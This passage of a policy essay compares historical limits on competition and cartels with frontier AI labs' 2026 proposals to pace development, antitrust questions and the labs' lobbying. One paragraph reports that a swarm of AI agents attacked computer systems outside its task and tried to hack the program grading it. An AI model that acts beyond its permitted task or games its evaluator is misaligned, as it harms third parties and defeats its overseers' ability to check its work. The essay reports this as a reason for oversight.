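| NRA codes | Prices, output, wages | NRA compliance offices | Loss of an emblem, rare prosecutions | Few | Cheated | 1933–35, failing from early 1934 | Probably not |
| Cigarettes | Television and radio advertising | Anyone watching or listening | Hardly needed | Almost none | Bought print advertising, then offered coupons | Since 1971 | Unclear |
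| Airlines | Fares, new airlines | Civil Aeronautics Board | Refusal of fares or routes | Airlines within California | Added flights | 1938–78 | Mostly not |
| Trucking | New carriers, prices | Interstate Commerce Commission | Refusal of a permit | Carriers within one state | Could buy more trucks | 1935–80 | No |
| CFCs | Production and use | Governments, then air-monitoring stations | Trade bans on non-members | None by 2009 | Sold substitutes | Since 1989 | Yes |
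| Whaling | Total Antarctic catch | Whaling countries' own inspectors | Left to each government | Several before the war | Bought more boats, hid catches | Too high to restrain anyone by 1962/63 | No |
| Facial recognition | Use by Washington State agencies | Outside testers, the agencies | Loss of agency sales | Suppliers to everyone else | Could sell elsewhere | Since 2020 | Perhaps a little |

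Only the NRA codes and the whaling quota clearly failed, and firms that broke them had little reason to expect punishment. For most of the limits that held, someone other than the competitors checked compliance and could withhold something the firms needed, such as permission to ship oil, a new air route or time in a wind tunnel.

A limit that lasts can also be a bad one. The airline and trucking rules each lasted at least forty years, and customers would probably have been better off without them.

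### What cartels add

Cartels, in which competitors agree to raise prices or sell less, face problems much like those of firms that want to limit a race. Their members have to divide up sales, catch cheats and cope with outsiders. There are also far more cartels to study than limits on races. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed nine samples and found that the average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years, depending on the sample. Many collapsed within a year, while a few lasted for decades. The ten-year average came from Japanese export cartels, which the state actively supported.

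Detailed histories of 19 industries, covering 50 cartels, help explain why cartels ended. The median cartel lasted six years. New competitors ended just over a third of the cartels, and disputes over terms ended about a quarter. War ended 15% and legal action a little over 10%, while cheating ended only three cartels.

That last figure is low beside East Texas because a cartel that survived long enough to attract a historian had usually dealt with cheating already. Members of a citric acid cartel in the 1990s shared monthly sales figures, and a company that exceeded its quota had to buy from one that had fallen short. In larger, less detailed samples, cheating and disagreement together account for 24–59% of breakups, so the low figure also depends on being able to tell the two apart. The evidence on newcomers is easier to interpret. American salt producers tried repeatedly to fix prices in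 the nineteenth century, and each attempt collapsed within a year or two because others could easily start making salt.

Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. Antitrust authorities ended almost 80% of them, sometimes after a member confessed in exchange for leniency. About a sixth had already fallen apart because of cheating or competition from outsiders. The vitamin B6 cartel, for example, gave up after Chinese producers increased their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993.

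They then estimated what made a cartel more likely to collapse on its own in any given year. Collapse was less likely if members had agreed in advance how to compensate those who sold less than their share, and more likely if they punished cheats. The punishment probably wasn't the cause, since members who resort to it often disagree about the terms already. The evidence for compensation is also uncertain. Zhou examined 135 European cartels and found a significant link between a similar scheme and how long they lasted only after correcting for which cartels had chosen to use it.

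A cartel was also more likely to collapse if one member earned too little to pay the interest on its debts. Such a company, like the East Texas operators who pumped more as the price fell, needs money now and can't wait for the benefits of restraint. General interest rates made no difference among the 81 cartels. But Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, a study of more than 500 American cartels, found that breakups were more common when real interest rates were high.

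The number of members had no effect on whether the 81 cartels collapsed, although the most crowded Texas oil field was the hardest to control. In half of the cartels' industries, the four largest firms had at least 80% of the market, so the study offers little guidance on an industry with hundreds of small producers.

Cartels are also a misleading comparison because most of those in the later studies were secret and illegal. Their members could not take a cheat to court or ask a government inspector to check the figures, and even keeping good records was risky. Cartels that relied on a trade association were less likely to collapse on their own, but the authorities were more likely to break them up. Prosecutors chose which cartels ended up in the sample, so it probably leaves out many that failed quickly and some that nobody caught.

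Cheats and outsiders should therefore be less of a problem for a public limit than for a cartel. But bargaining may be no easier. The whaling countries, for example, could not agree on how to split 80% of the catch.

### Ostrom's conditions for shared resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share a fishery, forest or irrigation system. These communities face a similar race, but their arrangements are usually open and legal. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she proposed eight conditions that characterise lasting arrangements. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, split three of these conditions in two and checked them against 77 cases described by other researchers. The counts below come from their data and leave out cases where the condition or the outcome was unclear.

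| Condition | Succeeded with it | Succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
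| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties that increase with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government respects users' right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Local bodies work within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Communities that had any given condition did better than those that lacked it, but the table probably overstates the effect of some conditions. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the cases with a stricter definition of success. Successful communities averaged 8.7 of the 11 conditions and unsuccessful ones 4.3. The conditions tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. Researchers may also look harder for good rules in a fishery they already know is thriving.

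Enforcement can also be a response to failure rather than its cause. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 Indian community forests in which those with guards were in worse condition. Villagers had probably hired guards because their forest was already in trouble, much as cartels punish members when the members are already quarrelling.

Findings from small irrigation communities may not apply to multinational companies. In *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems*, Fleischman, Ban and colleagues (2014) looked at five much larger cases, including the ozone treaty, Atlantic bluefin tuna and pollution in the Rhine. They found support for clear boundaries, monitoring and penalties, but none for making monitors answer to resource users, which had the strongest support in the smaller communities. They acknowledge that five cases are only enough to suggest ideas.

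The difference is probably whether the monitor answers to somebody who loses when a user cheats. In a village, a farmer who takes too much water takes it from the people the monitor answers to, so they want the monitor to be honest. A Soviet whaling inspector, by contrast, answered to the government that set the fleet's production targets.

### What predicts each outcome

Limits seem most likely to hold when an independent party measures compliance and the penalty for cheating exceeds the gain. The strongest evidence comes from changes within a single industry, because most other conditions stayed the same. East Texas operators ignored their quotas until they needed a certificate to ship oil. CFC-11 emissions fell after scientists detected illegal production, even without a large fine.

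Control over outsiders ranks second because it doesn't stop members from cheating, as the Soviet whalers and the Chinese CFC factories did. The cartel studies offer good evidence that it matters, and the lack of it helps explain why the whaling agreements of the 1930s failed.

Profitable substitutes probably also help, but the evidence comes mostly from the contrast between chemical companies and whalers. In *Governing the invisible commons*, Epstein, Pérez and colleagues (2014) suggest that the ozone treaty succeeded through a combination of factors, including substitutes, better science and having few large producers. Having few competitors is a weaker predictor by itself, as whaling showed.

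Almost all of these rules had industry support, so that support is a poor predictor of capture. Capture depends more on what a rule limits. Rules that restricted prices or kept out newcomers usually cost customers money, as with airlines, trucking and many NRA codes. Rules aimed directly at a harm, such as CFCs or filthy workshops, did more for the public. Oil quotas did some of both.

Firms that expect to win the race, such as the small oil producers and the efficient macaroni makers, are the most likely to defect. Firms close to bankruptcy may also defect. Even firms with neither motive may start to cheat once they see others get away with it, as the lumber companies did. Similarly, associations that accepted a rule when it looked inevitable may lobby to weaken it if a change of government gives them a chance of succeeding.

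### Closing the door to newcomers

Keeping newcomers out can help a limit last, but it can also turn the limit into a privilege. Cartels that worked to exclude newcomers were somewhat less likely to collapse, and communities with clear membership rules did much better than those without. Congress helped the pollock cooperative survive by closing the fishery to newcomers. But barriers to entry also protected airlines and truckers for decades from competitors who might have charged less.

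Admitting newcomers freely can also be expensive. East Texas ended up with thousands of needless wells because each new well came with a quota. The ozone treaty took a better approach by putting newcomers under the limit instead of keeping them out. A new factory could still make CFCs if its country stayed within its allowance. Another option is to let newcomers buy a share from an existing firm, as whaling companies could in 1932. That keeps the total fixed, but it gives existing firms something valuable to sell.

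### How much eleven cases can show

These rankings are judgments, and another reader of the same cases could reasonably order them differently. The comparison table has five columns of possible causes. Even if each were only a yes or no, they could combine in 32 ways, and eleven cases can cover only about a third of those. The cases are also not independent, because four are American rules from 1933–38, when many politicians and executives blamed the Depression on too much competition.

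Several cases also don't fit the pattern. Airlines had an excellent way to compete without cutting fares, which should have undermined the limit on fares, yet the limit lasted forty years. Macaroni makers continued to compete less on price even as enforcement of their code was failing. Microsoft kept its ban on selling facial recognition to American police even though no authority could hold it to its promise.

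The whaling companies also kept to their private catch limit in 1932/33 without a government to enforce it, but whale oil was so cheap that they may not have wanted to catch many more whales. The cigarette ban and Washington's facial recognition law also imposed little that the companies opposed, so the fact that these two measures lasted is weak evidence that a more burdensome limit would.

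## What are the frontier AI labs asking governments to do?

Someone other than the competitors checked most of the limits that held. By the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was calling for an American law with similar checks, including outside evaluators inside every frontier lab and a government that could block a dangerous model. Other requests from the industry go less far. Lab employees asked in July for the means to slow AI down later. OpenAI's leaders want a limit but have not said where it should be, and AI companies have sought permission to agree on a slowdown among themselves. The White House has so far offered a voluntary accord.

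### The option to slow down

The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. It warns that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It describes a race much like the one in the potters' memorial, with each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added in a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

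The lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, because the world doesn't yet have them. They did not ask for any limit, whereas the potters asked for a ban on employing children under ten. Someone could sign the employees' statement while believing that development should continue at full speed for now. That probably helped it attract so many signatures, but it also makes a signature weak evidence that the person would accept any particular limit.

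The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but the comments published with the statement are personal and don't necessarily represent any company's views. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

Amodei had already written in a June essay that requests of this kind were not enough. He said safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on measures that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he now wanted mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

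### Amodei's speed limit

In September Amodei called for AI development itself to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. First, AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet.

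He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each lab would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who would check that it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff in a similar way. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

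Amodei thinks the 2023 calls to pause AI made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling more dangerous systems. Today's models can do both, and he argues that even an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair explanation of why he didn't want a slowdown earlier, but the benefit of one now depends on researchers using the time for safety work.

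It may be hard to get that much time without China's cooperation. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, points out that Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. If American labs were nine months ahead, they could spend those nine months on extra safety work before an unrestrained Chinese lab caught up. The rest of the year or two would have to come from an agreement with China or from measures that widened the lead.

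At the end of November Amodei set out what a law should contain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes his five principles, which would require:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
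- testing by government agencies or organisations they license, with government power to block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable
- embedded evaluators at every frontier lab
- a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement
- some control over how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry

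The speed limit could be a waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help develop future ones. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives its length as 60 to 90 days. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four rounds a year of each new model helping to build the next, a 60-day wait six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself 26. But a wait does not limit how much better each model can be than the last, which may be why Amodei also wants some control over the overall rate.

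The power to block training matters because a lab can use a model in its own research without releasing it, so a rule that covered only releases would leave out much of the race. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process so they aren't arbitrary or secret. Of all the labs' requests, this one comes closest to a binding constraint.

He would combine the law with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, to keep China from catching up in the meantime. He would also block Chinese companies from using data centres remotely and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Most of these measures would also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors, but a lab that expected to obey a speed limit would have good reason to want them anyway.

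### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says it is imperative both to keep building smarter AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei mainly fears that progress will outrun safety work. Altman and Brockman add that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what its developers intended, if it were far beyond human understanding.

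Amodei would restrict how fast capabilities grow, while OpenAI would cap the level they can reach. The two could be similar in practice, because OpenAI's limits would rise over time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

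To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that could come next. (Real models work with fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.) Then

perplexity = 1 ÷ geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next

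Suppose a model gives the words of a four-word sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave every word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Because lower is better, a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity, and all the labs would have to calculate it on the same text.

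Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't say where to set it, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. That makes their proposal much vaguer than Amodei's. They also address it at least partly to other labs, describing the commitment as one that "every frontier lab should be willing to make".

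OpenAI had made a more modest request in September, when Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and ways of reporting incidents, with the United States taking the lead. The same document lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, partly to help with alignment. Common measurements would be useful for any later limit, but wouldn't slow anyone down by themselves.

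### What the other labs have endorsed

The leaders of the other big labs have mostly supported these proposals in a sentence or two. Berkowitz reports that Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right" an hour after Amodei's September essay. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

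On 30 November Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview the same week that "there is no path forward without regulation", according to VandeHei and Allen.

These statements show support for the idea of a limit well beyond Anthropic. But Hassabis could agree with the direction of Amodei's plan and still object to a 90-day wait, and Suleyman's remark fits almost any law. The American Petroleum Institute also supported federal methane rules in general, then asked for later deadlines and the repeal of the fee.

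### Permission to coordinate

A legal limit would bind each lab separately, so the labs would not need to agree with their competitors. Without such a law, they could slow down together only by agreement, which antitrust law makes risky. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the coordination he wanted was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The "moat" in the administration's reply is a business term for something that protects a company from competitors.

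The requests would have different effects if governments granted them:

| Request | Would development have to slow? | Who would decide how much? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for pacing (*Pacing the Frontier*) | Not yet | Nobody yet |
| A law with a waiting period and power to block models (Amodei) | Yes | Lawmakers and regulators |
| Shared limits on superintelligence (OpenAI) | Yes, at each threshold | Unclear |
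| An antitrust exemption (Law360) | Only if the labs then agreed to it | The labs, unless the exemption set terms |

Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The combination looks suspicious because a company could use talk of regulation to win the exemption and then lose interest in regulation. But the two requests are consistent if a lab wants a slowdown and isn't sure that Congress will pass a law. The potters probably wouldn't have needed an Act of Parliament if they could have made an agreement that held.

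Legal scholarship gives the labs some support. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that joint safety testing and information sharing could reduce catastrophic risks, but that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent one. An article in Lawfare adds that merely expecting an antitrust challenge can discourage a cautious company. It suggests that Congress create safe harbours, which would make certain kinds of cooperation clearly legal, or copy the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

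Those remedies fit safety testing better than a slowdown. Two labs can compare how their models behave in tests at no loss to customers, but if they agree to delay their next models, customers wait longer for better AI and the labs can keep selling the old models without fear that a rival will make them obsolete. The delay could still be worth it. But the American carmakers accused of holding back pollution devices in the 1960s were also supposed to be cooperating for the public good, and a broad exemption would let the labs decide the purpose of their cooperation.

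*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and suggests a way to organise safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Existing law leaves some room for such talks, since a lab could ask the Justice Department to clear a joint testing plan in advance, as the whiting companies did with their own plan. The department would probably be less willing to clear a joint delay, because no government has capped AI development the way the whiting catch was capped.

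Officials have been somewhat open to clearer rules. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on possible new guidance about collaboration between competitors (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *Antitrust Agency Insights*). In April the acting head of the department's antitrust division said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but not through unlawful collaboration (Semafor, 2026, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*). At one point senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

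A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September went further and asked the labs to "immediately establish" a pacing framework that they would negotiate jointly and let third parties verify. The letter presented this as an addition to government action. Federal law might forbid the labs from making such an agreement.

An exemption could also come with supervision, as when Civil Aeronautics Board staff observed the airlines' talks about cutting flights. A lab that only wanted to slow down safely should have little reason to object.

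### What governments have offered

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026).

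The accord recommends outside evaluators across the industry, which is part of Amodei's first step. None of its reported terms limits the pace of development, and it mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Amodei told reporters that it was "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. The vice president said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

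Amodei's third step has made a little progress. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed it. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it doesn't restrain either country's labs.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the pact that Hassabis endorsed. On 30 November, he called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The compact overlaps with Amodei's first three principles but would not obviously slow AI development.

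By 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen could point to no new laws and no real enforcement. This may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, said AI would be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so a law would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

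### Is this an attempt at capture?

Sacks thinks it obviously is. His main argument is that big labs can absorb fixed costs, "especially when their product is a single model family", but companies making many small, specialised models cannot.

The labs reply that small companies would be exempt from most of this. Amodei's principles apply to frontier models, and another Lawfare article notes that he has repeatedly asked for fewer hurdles for smaller companies that do not work at the frontier. Such an exemption should protect most of the businesses Sacks describes if the law defines "frontier" narrowly. It would be less help to a start-up trying to reach the frontier, which would face compliance costs before it had the revenue to cover them.

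VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially ones that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. The Victorian commissioners had the same worry about small workshops. A rule that exempts small developers can't cover every dangerous model, so some of what Sacks calls capture may simply be a consequence of covering more of the risk.

In September Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". But a lab could decline to slow down alone and still sincerely want a limit, as in the two-firm example. Two labs slowing down together would each lose less than one doing so alone, but they would need the kind of agreement the administration has refused to exempt from antitrust law.

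A more persuasive suspicion is that the labs want to head off stricter regulation. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Senator Bernie Sanders has been pushing for a forced pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal, and Amodei's waiting period would be much easier for Anthropic to accept. Rules that companies support for this reason can still work. DuPont preferred a compromise treaty on CFCs to a faster American phase-out, and the treaty worked well.

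The details of OpenAI's earlier plan give better grounds for concern. In June the company published a framework for federal regulation that included preemption, under which federal law would override state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework specified preemption far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rest depended on. If Congress passed it in that form, companies could be free of state rules well before the federal ones were ready. A company may reasonably prefer one set of rules to fifty, as some railroads did, but a law could keep the state rules in force until the federal tests exist.

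None of these proposals can meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture yet, because there is no rule to examine. For now, the best evidence is what each proposal would let the labs decide for themselves. Amodei's plan would give a government the final say over dangerous models. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they also want the labs to agree on the limits. An antitrust exemption without conditions would leave the pace of development to the companies that gain from setting it. Governments would also have little real control if regulators had to rely on the labs to interpret the tests, as governments once relied on chemical companies to say which substitutes for CFCs were ready. Cohen therefore stresses the need for "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies".

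## Have the labs acted as their requests imply?

AI company leaders asked for regulation three years before they asked for a slowdown, and they have since had several state bills to support or oppose. OpenAI opposed the strictest of these bills and tried to soften another, while Anthropic supported the milder ones. Both companies also halted some of their work in 2026, mostly after their own AI agents misbehaved.

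### Altman asks for a licence

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. The agency would set safety standards and could withdraw a company's licence for breaking them. Independent auditors would check compliance. He asked for a binding constraint more clearly than OpenAI did in its proposal of November 2026, which named no enforcer.

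In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how much a European-style approval process would harm America in the AI race. Altman said it would be "disastrous". The administration at the time disliked such rules. By the summer of 2026, he was talking to White House officials about the "need" to slow AI development. He also said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' *Pacing the Frontier* statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

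AI's rapid progress could explain why Altman wanted a slowdown in 2026, but not why he favoured licences in 2023 and no longer did in 2025, when the models were stronger. Politics is a better explanation for that change. The American Petroleum Institute similarly changed its position on methane rules when Joe Biden took office.

### What the labs did about state bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have covered his own company, xAI. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also supported it, including some at companies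 that opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Anthropic first asked legislators to drop a planned state agency from the bill and to limit the state's power to sue before a model had caused harm. After legislators made many of the changes, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic was therefore willing to accept audits, but its request for weaker enforcement is a poor sign in a company that says it wants limits on everyone.

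California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law does not require outside audits, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act started out stricter, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law before she signed it that December.

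| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Leaned in favour after amendments |
| SB 53 (2025) | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Endorsed |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Supported the final version | Supported the final version |
| Federal law overriding state AI laws | In favour | Against a ten-year ban on state laws in 2025; wants states free to go further in most areas |

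The big labs gave up little by supporting SB 53 or the final RAISE Act, since they already published safety frameworks. Anthropic's position on federal law is stronger evidence of sincerity. Large companies usually prefer one national set of rules to fifty state ones, but Amodei wrote in November that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

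OpenAI may still be resisting audits. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, has accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in states including Massachusetts. Bores is not a neutral source, since he sponsored the RAISE Act, and a group co-founded by OpenAI's president has campaigned against him.

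### Money on both sides

That group is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among its founding backers in 2025. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, also name Mark Zuckerberg as a founder and say the group pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Zuckerberg's company, Meta, set up its own super PACs. In November 2025 Leading the Future chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target.

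A year later Brockman signed OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence. The two positions are technically compatible, because the super PAC says it wants one national framework instead of many state laws. But a donor who wanted a strict national limit could have chosen a better first target than the sponsor of a safety law.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation cost more than signing a statement would have, but a law those candidates passed might also suit Anthropic better than it suits its competitors.

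*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024. Most of the experts worried more about industry getting weak rules or none than about it getting rules too strict for small competitors, the outcome critics often assume AI companies would seek. Most also thought that industry had not yet captured American AI policy. The interviews left out anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so they provide little evidence about the companies' motives.

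Birhane and colleagues found a similar pattern in 100 news articles, where they identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. One of the most common arguments was that regulation stifles innovation. The count shows which tactics reporters write about, and Birhane and colleagues don't claim it measures how much capture occurs. The count also covers the whole AI industry, including companies that never asked for a slowdown.

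### How well the labs kept earlier promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine others joined later. They promised, for example, to have models tested before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric, using only what each had made public.

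The average score was just over half. OpenAI did best, with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them got zero. A low score can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without saying so, and with no inspector, the public can't tell which. Companies do have good reasons not to publish details of their security.

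At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Twelve companies published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded these on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best practice from each of its competitors would have reached 52%.

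That study grades the plans but does not assess whether companies followed them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety report on it. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its testing.

### Promises to pause that depend on rivals

The labs have also rewritten their own safety policies to account for competitors that take fewer precautions. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has let it relax its safeguards if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first announce the change publicly and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind noted in its 2025 framework that its precautions would protect society only if other developers took similar ones.

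Anthropic made the biggest change. In its original 2023 policy, it promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new version, it would delay development only if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is hard to reconcile with what it agreed to in Seoul, where the commitment to hold back a dangerous model did not depend on who was ahead.

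A conditional promise makes sense for a company in a race, but if every lab waits for the others, none of them slows down. In *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who has long campaigned for a pause, says the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. The labs' opposition to SB 1047 lends his argument some support, though one state's law would not have bound Chinese developers.

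Anthropic may now meet its own first condition. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September that the company was winning the race, and in November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among all models. As for the second condition, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The policy therefore arguably already calls for some delay, but Anthropic alone decides whether it does.

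### What the labs paused in 2026

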